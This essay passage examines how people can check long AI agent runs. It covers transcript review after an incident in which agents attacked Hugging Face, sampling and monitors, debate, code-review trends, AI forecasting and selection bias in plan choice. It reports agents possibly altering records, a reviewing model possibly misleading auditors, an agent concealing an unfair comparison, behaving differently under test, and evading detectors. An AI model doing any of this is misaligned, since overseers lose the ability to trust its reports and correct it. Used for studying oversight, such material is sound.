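### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside reviewers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study the records at its offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they planned to stay two days but stayed six, over three visits.

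They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, many of them several million tokens long, and over 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours in total, or about eight minutes per transcript if they do nothing else. Reading a one-million-token transcript takes about 52 hours.

The reviewers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. By the last visit, the agents could process up to 400 million tokens a minute. Reading speed was no longer the main obstacle, but the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the reviewers found hard to check. The original messages made little sense without a lot of context, and the analysis was often hard to follow too.

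The reviewers caught some mistakes. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which nobody noticed for some time, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and so described its conduct too charitably. METR expects that the reviewers missed other errors, and can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misled them. The reviewers also couldn't rule out that agents had altered or deleted some of the records before the investigation began.

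METR says the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. It is less confident in these findings, however, than in those about simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that investigating causes as well could take weeks or months.

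### Reading part of a run

A reviewer with too much to read could sample instead. Suppose a run has 2,000 steps, and she picks some at random and recognises a bad step whenever she sees one. Her chance of finding at least one is:

| Bad steps in the run | She reads 100 | She reads 500 | She reads 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 76% | 97% |
| 20 | 64% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

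Reading a random sample of steps works well for auditing sloppy agents that make the same mistake repeatedly, but it can easily miss a single disastrous step, such as signing the wrong contract. To have a 95% chance of finding that step in a 2,000-step trajectory, an auditor would have to read 1,900 steps.

An auditor could have a program check every step, but false alarms add up. Even a checker that wrongly flags only 0.5% of good steps will raise an average of ten false alarms in a clean run of 2,000 steps. If each takes fifteen minutes to investigate, the auditor spends two and a half hours on false alarms.

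Sampling is more useful for questions about many runs. Mohl and colleagues wanted to know how many transcripts someone must examine, without finding a fault, to conclude that fewer than 5% of runs have it. If a share $q$ of runs have the fault and the examiner notices it with probability $s$, the chance of finding nothing in $n$ runs is $(1-qs)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-qs)}$$

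The assumed value of $s$ is 80% for people, which requires about 75 transcripts, and 50% for an automated scanner, which requires about 120. Those numbers are manageable, but people would have to read about 3,700 transcripts to rule out a fault rate above one run in a thousand. A low fault rate across many runs also doesn't show that the particular run an auditor is reviewing is safe.

None of this helps if every step is acceptable and only the combination is harmful. Suppose that at step 212 the energy agent redirects the cold store's temperature alarms to the night guard, because the manager had complained of being woken at home. At step 1,640 it replaces the guard with cameras so that the firm no longer has to heat the guardroom. Both steps are sensible, but now nobody will hear the alarm if the compressors fail at night.

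If two steps in a 2,000-step trajectory are bad only in combination, a reviewer who judges each step separately will miss the problem, even if she reads all 2,000. She has to see both steps and connect them, and a random sample of 100 steps would include both only about once in 400 tries.

### Summaries that link back to the record

The reviewer could instead read a summary that lets her check each statement against the original. *Transect*, a software tool developed mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, produces such summaries. It puts the whole run on one timeline. Simple programs mark facts already in the log, such as when a sub-agent started or how many tokens a step used. Language models then label each of the main agent's outputs with an activity from a list the evaluator wrote in advance. Each label links to the part of the record it describes.

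For the run that produced the machine-learning paper, this reduced 580 outputs to 129 phases. The models labelled only two outputs as forming hypotheses, compared with 56 as reflecting, and most of the tokens went to writing and reviewing the manuscript. The timeline gives a reader these counts and shows her which passages to check, whereas reading the whole transcript might give her only a vague sense that the agent rarely had ideas.

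The count may still be wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every output five times and gave about 82% of them the same label each time. Pilditch and colleagues point out that this consistency doesn't make the labels correct, and they had no human labels to compare them with. A single label per output would also miss any hypotheses the agent formed in outputs that were mainly for something else.

A reviewer who relies on the summary also has to assume that the log recorded what mattered. *Transect* labels a sub-agent by what the main agent asked it to do, which may differ from what the sub-agent did. An add-on traced which agents had read files that others had written, which could help reveal actions that are harmful in combination across agents. It found 922 such connections, but the purpose of 558 remained unclear.

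An audit is most dependable when it checks facts that need no judgment. Pilditch and colleagues looked up the references in the agent's paper and in the human paper on the same question. They could not confirm 18 of the agent's 46 references, compared with 4 of the 69 in the human paper. Some of the 18 may be real works missing from the databases, but the search gave a reviewer a short list to check without reading any of the trajectory.

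### Choosing which decisions to show

A summary still covers the whole run, but a reviewer may want to see only the decisions that matter. Suppose one step out of 2,000 is bad, and a monitor that picks 20 steps for her to read includes it 60% of the time. Picking 20 steps at random would include it only 1% of the time, so even an unreliable monitor could save her a lot of work.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this ability for software work. One part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. In one session, the agent's clean-up routine risked deleting data the user wanted to keep. The monitor gets only the part of the session before the objection and must identify the decision and the evidence for it.

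Their method, called an evidence-grounded behaviour graph, first groups each request with the actions and responses that followed, keeping a link to the source. This step doesn't use a language model. A language model then reads the organised record. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the best of eight models on this measure, cited at least one of the passages that human annotators considered essential in 61% of sessions, up from 55% with the raw record. In the other 39%, the citations would not have led a user to any of those passages.

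Monitors also did worse on longer records. Averaged over three models, they cited relevant evidence in 67% of sessions in the shortest third and 42% in the longest third. The new method raised the figure for the longest third by about 11 percentage points. These sessions averaged about 54,000 tokens, and the run in *Transect* was about 240 times as long.

Another part of the test supports auditing methods over simply checking results. The researchers changed five behaviours in each of 100 programs so that they no longer matched the documentation, and the programs' existing tests caught none of the 500 changes. Monitors that inspected the code explained many of them, and the eight models' average scores under the new method ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 out of 1.

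The user results consist of five worked cases. In one, an agent reported that its new method beat the old one, but it had given the new method a larger search budget. The agent disclosed this only with the monitor. Such cases show that the tool can bring up useful facts, but they don't measure how many problems users would otherwise miss or how much time they would save. Sun and colleagues' benchmark takes its targets from users' objections, so it can't test whether monitors find decisions that harmed users without their noticing.

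To pick out the *consequential* decisions, a monitor needs some forecast of their effects. A monitor that flags unfamiliar steps, as Arbital proposes, doesn't need that forecast, but it would let through both the alarm change and the removal of the guard. A monitor that looks for consequences might catch the combination, but only if it works out what happens when the compressors fail at night.

### Scanning every run for known faults

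Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search 2,184 transcripts for particular faults, such as breaking an instruction. In an airline booking test, they found agents paying with the wrong credit card. This receives the same score as any other failed booking, though a customer would not see the two as equivalent. The team had already spent about $1,000 running a ready-made agent from the test's official code when the search revealed that the agent had been given examples from the test itself.

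The researchers checked samples of the flagged runs by hand and found that between 87% and 100% of the flags were right, depending on the test. They did not measure how many faults the search had missed, because that would have required reading long, complicated transcripts that the search had not flagged. This is a serious problem for estimating the verification burden, because the false-acceptance rate $m$ often matters most and becomes harder to measure as the runs get longer.

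Mohl and colleagues compared human reviewers with scanners they wrote to detect four kinds of fault in tests of AI agents, including tools that don't work and answers the agent could find without doing the task. In five widely used benchmarks, the scanners found real problems, including some that people reviewing a random sample would have been unlikely to find. The scanners also missed some problems, and their performance varied considerably with the benchmark, the fault and the model. The people who labelled the 742 test transcripts for the comparison could see what the scanners had reported, so they may have copied some of the scanners' mistakes.

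A scanner is most useful when someone can describe the fault beforehand. The distributor could scan every run for contracts longer than two years or untested software, which would take the reviewer almost no time. It would be much harder to write a description that covers the missing night guard without also flagging hundreds of harmless pairs of steps.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In theory, a person could check a very long piece of work while judging only a small, fixed amount of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves results of this kind for two AI models that argue over whether a solution is correct.

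Suppose one model labels a 2,000-step calculation of next year's electricity bill correct and another labels it incorrect. To narrow the dispute, the models first compare their running totals after step 1,000. If the totals match, the mistake must come later, so the models next compare totals after step 1,500. If the totals differ, the models next compare them after step 500. After about eleven comparisons, they have found a single step where their inputs match but their outputs differ. A person then checks that step to find out which model is wrong.

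In doubly-efficient debate, the person does the same amount of work whether the calculation has 2,000 steps or 2 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, where a human rater would read only a small, fixed number of sentences. The method is called "doubly" efficient because the honest model also needs to do little more work than solving the problem would take, whereas earlier theory let the debating models use unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also extend the proofs to human judgments that vary at random.

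Debate therefore reduces the burden of checking more than any of the other approaches, but it also assumes the most. Someone must be able to break the task into steps that a person can judge, and those steps together must settle the question. The second model must also be able to find the mistake. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest model makes an argument whose flaw is so hard to find that the honest model may be unable to identify the wrong step. The paper explores protocols that would avoid debate by requiring a single model to prove its answer.

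Debate also fails to expose the harmful combination if the models argue only about whether each of the agent's steps followed the rules, because every step did. They could instead debate whether the stock would survive a compressor failure, and the second model could win by pointing out that nobody would get the alarm. But that debate is about the outcome, so the person who judges the last disputed step may be judging a small forecast.

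### What firms do when there is too much to review

Software companies already have more AI-written work than people can easily review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) counted pull requests by 802 developers at a company with a "2x" productivity mandate. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before merging it. Pull requests per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

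If these figures cover the same months, people reviewed about 60% more pull requests per developer than before, but the number with no human review rose about sixfold. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work skip human review rather than by reviewing faster.

Two simple measures of quality, the share of pull requests that the company merged and the share that it later reverted (undid), barely changed. On one estimate, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. This makes a sudden, large increase in obviously broken code unlikely.

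It is much weaker evidence about the quality of review. The share of changes that pass is

$$\text{merge rate}=(1-p)(1-r)+p\,m$$

with $p$, $m$ and $r$ defined as before, but for changes instead of plans. Suppose 10% of changes are bad, and reviewers accept 20% of the bad ones and reject 10% of the good ones. They merge 83%. If 15% of changes later become bad and reviewers accept 43% of those, the merge rate is still 83%, but bad changes that get through have gone from 2% of all changes to 6.5%. He and colleagues make the same point in words when they warn that the merge rate says little about quality once the review itself has become lenient or automated.

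Reverts have a different problem, which is that someone must notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it. With fewer people reading the code, a fault may go unnoticed for longer, and a developer who finds it may write a new fix instead of reverting. So the rates could be flat because AI reviewers are as good as people, because human review achieved little in the first place, or because faults are building up unnoticed. To tell these explanations apart, the company could plant known faults in some changes and count how many each kind of review catches.

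Other studies suggest that people are also reading less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review.

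He and colleagues report that AI-written changes received about 9% *more* human comments than others after the mandate, which seems to conflict with this. But those changes were about 56% larger, so they got roughly 30% fewer comments per line. Cleaner code could explain some of the decline, but probably not all of it. All these studies concern finished changes to code. To learn how the agent arrived at a change, a reviewer would also have to read the trajectory.

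### Why a forecast need not take longer

Forecasting an outcome doesn't have to take more work when the plan is longer. Whether the energy agent takes forty steps or 2,000, the distributor wants to know how far the bill will fall, whether the fish will stay frozen and what the firm will owe. A forecaster might answer by looking at what happened to similar firms, without reading most of the steps. She can also do this before the run, when most of the steps don't exist yet. A method audit at that stage can cover only an outline, and a reviewer who wants to approve every step has to follow the agent as it works.

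Her errors may grow, though. Suppose her estimate of each step's effect on the bill is off by about £100. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the total grows with the square root of the number of steps, from about £630 for forty steps to about £4,500 for 2,000. If they are all in the same direction, the total error grows from £4,000 to £200,000. She may also miss side effects altogether, and a longer plan has more steps that could cause them.

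In the earlier example, the reviewer audited ten steps an hour, so 2,000 steps would take her 200 hours. With the same invented error rates, this audit has a lower burden than a one-hour forecast only if acting on a bad plan loses the firm more than about 33,000 hours. If the longer plan makes the forecaster miss 80% of bad plans instead of 50%, the threshold drops to about 16,500 hours. These figures assume that the reviewer's accuracy stays the same for all 200 hours.

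## How well a plan's effects can be forecast

The distributor's one-hour forecast covers both whether the plan will cut the bill (a *goal forecast*) and whether it will do anything else the firm would mind (a *side-effect forecast*). A reviewer who is very good at goal forecasts can still be very bad at side-effect forecasts.

### Predicting the win without the moves

Chess players have a formula for the goal forecast. A player's Elo rating summarises her past results. If her rating is $D$ points above her opponent's, her expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

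$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

A grandmaster rated 2,500 has an expected score of 0.99 against a club member rated 1,700. Someone who has never seen a chessboard can calculate this from the ratings, but only someone who could find the grandmaster's moves herself could reliably predict them.

Now suppose a spectator wants to know whether the grandmaster will still have her queen at the end. The ratings don't help, because she might keep the queen or give it up for a quick win, and only someone who understands the game could guess which. If her rating were 200 points higher, her win would be more certain, but it would be just as hard to predict whether she keeps the queen.

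Likewise, if the energy agent has cut the bill by at least a tenth at 95 of 100 similar firms, the reviewer doesn't need to read step 1 to expect it to do so again. But she can't tell from those 95 bills whether any of the firms lost its night guard.

Even the goal forecast assumes that the agent is pursuing the firm's goal, and not just a lower meter reading.

### Yudkowsky's objection to both checks

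Yudkowsky makes the strongest case against forecasting an advanced AI's effects in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that is smarter than us in some domain will consider options that we don't think of.
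2. Its output passes through the real world, which we only partly understand, before it has the effects we care about.
3. The plans we would most want from it depend on facts that it has discovered and we haven't.
4. So we can't use our own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do.

He concludes that people "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good". He says that if we could fully understand an AI's plans in some domain in advance, the AI would be much weaker than humans in that domain.

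*AGI Ruin* also gives reasons to doubt that a reviewer could audit the method instead of forecasting its effects. It describes the AI's thinking as utterly alien, built from concepts that wouldn't translate into ours. Words record only the surface even of human thought, and a sufficiently aware AI can choose what it shows us in order to deceive us. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the thirteenth century who is shown the design for an air conditioner. Even if the design is correct and he can follow every step, he can't tell why the air comes out cold, because the design uses physical laws he doesn't know.

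The argument is about *pivotal acts*, actions drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and it seems much stronger for plans that depend on unknown physics than for the distributor's plan. It also sets a higher standard than most reviewers need to meet. A reviewer can approve a plan without knowing all its effects, as long as she knows that none of them is unacceptable, and sometimes she can put a limit on the harm without predicting it. The three-year contract states the most it can cost. A separate thermostat that switches the old controls back on at −15°C would protect the fish from many faults in the new software, including ones she hadn't thought of. Yudkowsky would reply that such barriers hold only relatively weak AIs. That may be true, but those are the AIs that firms currently have to check.

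Christiano rejects the argument more directly. He thinks it is probably wrong and certainly overconfident, because checking a solution is much easier than producing one in nearly every field of research and development. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth guesses that this belief explains most of their disagreement. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* also reports that Christiano is optimistic about verification while MIRI is pessimistic. It adds that Christiano might change his mind if he saw AIs become deceptive and learned how they respond to simple oversight.

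Experience in research and development supports Christiano, but engineers mostly check things by building and testing them. That is good evidence that trial runs work, and weaker evidence that anyone can judge a plan by reading it. The difficulty of checking also depends on what the engineer is checking for. A firm that buys a piece of software can quickly test whether it produces invoices. Security holes are much more like side effects, and confirming that the software has none may take longer than writing it did.

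Producing a solution is sometimes easier than checking one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will. The writer can stick to simple programs, while the checker has to handle any program submitted. A reviewer can gain some of the writer's advantage by rejecting every plan she can't verify, which is roughly what conservative planning does, but she will then reject more acceptable plans.

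The alignment researcher Jan Leike defends a version of Christiano's claim in which the checker gets some help. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he says that people are bad at finding bugs in code, but can judge whether something is a bug much more easily once a language model has pointed to the line and the input that triggers it. This would help with side effects too. The reviewer might never connect the rerouted alarm with the missing guard on her own. If a model connected them for her, she could confirm the problem in a minute, but she would still depend on the model to find it.

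### How well people forecast interventions

The economists DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 treatments, such as different rates of pay, would affect how hard people worked at a dull typing task. The experts' average forecast was fairly accurate and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. As a group, the experts predicted the size of the effects better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments, which is what the distributor needs to do when it chooses between plans. DellaVigna and Pope also identified "superforecasters" among the non-experts who went on to beat the experts.

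A larger collection of forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers post planned studies and ask others to predict the findings. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed the first 100 projects, which attracted 53,298 forecasts. The platform puts the number of forecasters at more than 4,700. For the 66 projects with results, the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger, but forecasters overestimated the effects on average.

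DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics forecast slightly more accurately than other people, but expertise in the particular field didn't help. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. So if the distributor asked five refrigeration consultants about step 36, it should probably average their answers rather than rely on the one who sounded most certain.

These results are moderately encouraging for goal forecasts. They don't cover the kind of side effects that worry the distributor, because in each case a researcher had chosen the effect to measure and told the forecasters what it was.

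### AI forecasters

Until recently, a good forecast required skilled human forecasters. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a forecast from superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. The company FutureSearch offers an AI forecast for a few dollars in ten minutes.

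The AI forecasts are also good. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from series such as share prices and economic statistics, while market questions come from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was a system from Cassi AI, with a p-value of 0.41 in a test of equal accuracy. It was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

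A high p-value means only that the test couldn't detect a difference. Also, the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so comparing them with newer AI systems relies on a statistical adjustment that the institute admits is getting less reliable. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with human performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same caveat and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

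Dominus (2026) makes a more awkward criticism for the distributor in *The Copier Line*. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August 2026, none did better than that price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. A forecaster who copied the price would therefore have looked excellent. The distributor's reviewer has no price to copy, because there is no market on whether the fish will thaw.

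Tournament results are similar. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest on questions such as the price of oil. The Hindustan Times points out that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, likens such wins to exhibition results.

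In a stricter comparison that summer, ten professional forecasters faced a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by an average of 20.03 points per question.

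The best AI forecasters are probably about as good as very good human ones on questions like these. Cutting the distributor's forecast from an hour to ten minutes would lower its burden only from 7.96 hours to about 7.13, because false acceptances account for five of those hours. A faster forecast would help much more if the firm used the time saved to ask better questions.

### Predicting the results of experiments

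Approving a plan requires a forecast of what the plan will cause, whereas tournament questions are mostly about what will happen. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested language models on causal questions by giving them the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and asking for the size of each effect. *AI Forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on earlier claims of AI superiority that used questions with known answers, because the answers can leak into the test. To reduce this risk, Vivalt gave the models no internet access and used results that first became public after each model's training data ended, though she can't entirely rule out leaks.

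She measures error in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome. If the distributor's daily bill had an SD of £100, an error of 0.05 SD would be £5. The figures below cover 862 forecasts from 21 papers.

| Forecast | Median error | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 SD | 0.098 SD | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 SD | 0.122 SD | 0.035 |

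Always predicting no effect would have given a mean squared error of 0.040, and Astra's forecasts cut that error nearly in half. Vivalt also cites a 2026 study in which language models predicted the results of survey experiments and of some megastudies (large experiments that test many interventions at once).

The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges that were meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, and forecasts with wider ranges had larger errors. A reviewer could therefore accept the narrow forecasts and investigate the wide ones, which makes the ranges more useful to her than human forecasters' confidence.

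Vivalt could score forecasts only for effects that a researcher had thought of, measured and published. AI models drew up 14,103 questions from the registrations of 39 studies, but most had no unique numerical answer in the finished papers, and 1,459 remained after further checks. Forecasts also tended to be better when study descriptions were longer, whereas an agent's plan might describe step 36 in a single line.

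### From clear questions to side effects

It is partly an open question whether this skill carries over to the distributor's problem. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that language models' forecasting ability varied greatly with what the researchers asked and how they asked it.

A reviewer who asks what will happen "if we do this" is asking for a conditional forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AIs on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AIs were still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

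Some conditional forecasts are accurate but useless for decisions. Suppose the cold store's operators run the compressors for 20 hours on hot days, when the fish reach −18°C, and for 12 hours on mild days, when they stay at −21°C. A model trained on these records will associate fewer compressor hours with colder fish. Its predictions will be right as long as the operators keep to this pattern. But if the agent uses the model to predict the effect of cutting the hours in August, it will forecast colder fish, when in fact the cut will make them thaw.

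Statisticians write the probability of $Y$ when we see $X$ as $P(Y\mid X)$, and the probability of $Y$ when we bring $X$ about as $P(Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X))$. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) tested forecasting models on both, using up to 102,340 weekly records from shops. More data improved the models' forecasts, but it improved their estimates of a price change's effects only when prices had not been responding to demand. A model trained specifically for causal inference did no better. A firm that chose its forecaster by forecast accuracy alone could therefore get one of the worst at estimating a plan's effects, which is what a reviewer needs.

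The firm may also struggle to discover its forecaster's mistakes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) separates a forecast's accuracy for the action people take from its accuracy for the actions they don't take, which they never observe. If the reviewer rejects every plan that she expects to thaw the fish, she can count the plans she wrongly approved, because the fish will thaw, but she won't find out how many of the rejected plans were harmless.

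Time is another difficulty, because the supply contract lasts three years and the Metaculus Cup covers only about four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in March 2026 that the ForecastBench questions resolved by then were mostly the ones with the shortest horizons.

The hardest part of forecasting a plan's effects may be turning a worry into a question precise enough for forecasters to answer. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the author wanted to know whether a project to end respiratory infections would succeed. He asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and FutureSearch's system gave 7%. He could choose that measure because he knew the project's goal. "Will this plan do anything we would regret?" has no such measure, and tournament organisers don't score entrants on which questions they think to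 ask.

Each forecast costs a few dollars, so the distributor could afford to ask about 1,000 possible side effects, and another model could draw up the list. This is probably the best way to use AI forecasters to predict a plan's effects. "Will anyone hear the temperature alarm if the compressors fail at night?" is easy to answer once it is on the list. But a forecaster's accuracy doesn't help with a harm that nobody lists.

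### Simulating the plan

The firm could run the plan in a simulation instead of asking a forecaster. A simulator takes the current state of the world and a proposed action, and calculates the next state. It then applies each remaining action in the plan to the state produced by the one before. The firm could stop the agent before any step whose simulated result was unacceptable.

Simulated worlds also let researchers score forecasts about actions that nobody took. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts what will happen 30 to 210 turns later. The researchers can then copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play on to see what difference it makes. They describe these interventions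 as demonstrations and don't yet have a reliable measure of how much harder causal questions are than ordinary forecasts.

Forecasts were clearly less accurate further ahead. For numerical questions, such as how much money a civilisation will have, the average error was 4.8 times as large at 210 turns ahead as at 30. The models were especially bad at foreseeing poor results. Lee and colleagues mention a companion analysis in which each forecast included a level of wealth that the civilisation should have fallen below only 10% of the time. In the most distant forecasts, it fell below that level about half the time. A reviewer who treated that level as the worst case would often have been unprepared for the actual result.

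Freeciv has fixed rules and the simulator contains all of them, so it covers every effect a plan can have in the game. A simulator of the cold store might include the compressors, the weather and the price of electricity, but it would include the night guard only if somebody had thought to add him. Simulation therefore helps a reviewer work out the consequences of factors already on their list, including how those factors combine, but it doesn't identify factors missing from the list.

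### Trying the plan somewhere harmless

In a trial run, or *sandbox*, the agent's actions have real effects in a place where they can do little damage. The distributor could install the new control software on one spare freezer, fill it with tubs of water instead of fish, and watch it for a fortnight in August. This would replace part of the forecast with an observation, but the distributor would still have to predict whether the cold store will behave like the freezer.

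A trial can reveal harms that nobody thought to ask about. If the new software drained the backup battery, somebody would probably notice. A trial can also help people judge plans they can't understand. Yudkowsky's thirteenth-century customer could have switched on the air conditioner and felt the cold air without knowing any physics, but that trial wouldn't have warned him about damage to the ozone layer.

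The forty-step plan can show what a trial might be worth. Suppose a bad plan loses the firm 50,000 hours and the other figures stay the same. The firm now puts every plan that passes the first check through a trial, which takes 20 hours, catches 90% of the bad plans that reach it and never rejects a good one.

| First check | Burden without a trial | Burden with a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Method audit | 204.98 hours | 42.70 hours |
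| Outcome forecast | 502.96 hours | 68.84 hours |

The trial helps both checks, but the forecast more, because the forecast lets through more bad plans for the trial to catch. This shrinks the audit's advantage from 298 hours to 26. The trial also makes it more sensible to give the agent the job. With the audit alone, the firm would do better to reject every plan unless a good one saved more than about 231 hours, and adding the trial lowers that threshold to about 47 hours.

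Some steps can't be tested in advance. The distributor can't do a trial run of a three-year contract to see what happens to electricity prices. A trial on a single freezer also won't reveal harms that take years to appear or that depend on thousands of firms doing the same thing.

A capable agent that suspects a test, as Astra often does, might also behave differently during the trial. *AGI Ruin* argues that nobody can rely on observed behaviour to establish something an AI wants to hide. This is a serious problem for trials of an agent, but less so for trials of a finished product, such as the control software, if the firm installs exactly the program it tested and that program can't tell a freezer from a cold store.

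### The best-looking plan

An agent may draft a hundred plans and submit the one with the best forecast. Choosing the plan this way makes its forecast too optimistic, even if the forecaster is unbiased.

Let $v$ be a plan's true value and $e$ the error in its forecast, so that the forecast is $f=v+e$. Suppose that across the agent's plans $v$ and $e$ are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. The forecasts then have an SD of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the best-looking plan has an average forecast of

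$$2.51\times 1.41\approx 3.55$$

To find what it is really worth, use the rule for the expected value of a plan with a given forecast:

$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid f]=\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}\,f$$

where $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_e$ are the SDs of the true values and the errors. Both are 1 here, so the plan is worth half its forecast on average, or about 1.77. The other half is luck. The plan won partly by being good and partly because the forecaster happened to overrate it.

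| Plans the agent compares | Forecast for the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Searching more plans is still worthwhile, because the true value of the plan with the best forecast rises with the number compared. But the amount by which the forecast overstates that value grows just as fast, so a firm should trust the best forecast less when its agent has compared more plans.

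Forecasters can correct for this by shrinking their forecasts towards the average, as DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend for predictions of experiments. In the example above, the correction would halve each forecast's distance from the average. It should be much smaller for the models that Vivalt tested, since for the three newest, reported effects rose by 0.86 to 0.90 SD for each 1 SD rise in the forecast.

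Shrinking can also change which plan ranks higher. Suppose a familiar plan has a forecast of 3 with an error SD of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has a forecast of 4 with an error SD of 2. After shrinking, the estimates are 2.4 for the familiar plan and 0.8 for the unfamiliar one. This is a good argument for known methods, similar to Moore's argument for following rules. It assumes only that people make smaller mistakes about familiar plans, not that the plans are better.

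Normal errors are also rather mild. Suppose the forecasts are otherwise perfect, but one in a hundred is 10 points too high because the forecaster left out something important. An agent comparing 100 plans then has a 63% chance of encountering at least one such forecast. When it does, it will almost certainly choose an overrated plan, which is worth about as much as a plan picked at random.

The same arithmetic applies if $v$ is how acceptable a plan's method is and $f$ is the score that a judge model gives the method. If the agent submits the highest-scoring of 100 plans, the score will average 3.55 and the true acceptability 1.77. With a pass mark of 2.5, the submitted plan would pass about 98% of the time, although its true acceptability would usually be below the mark. A firm that switches from forecasts to method audits to avoid this problem will face it again once the agent selects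 plans by their audit scores.

Training can have the same effect without anyone comparing plans side by side. *AGI Ruin* warns that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect. The same risk applies to MONA's approval because it is also a forecast.

One remedy is to use a check that played no part in selecting the plan. Suppose the agent picks the winning plan using one forecaster, and a second, equally good forecaster then evaluates only that plan. If their errors are independent, the second forecaster will put the plan at 1.77 on average, which is correct. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will put the plan at about 2.66. A method audit may work well as this check, because the plans it misjudges will tend to differ from the ones a forecast misjudges. It will work much less well if the same language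 model wrote the plan, forecast its effects and audited its method.
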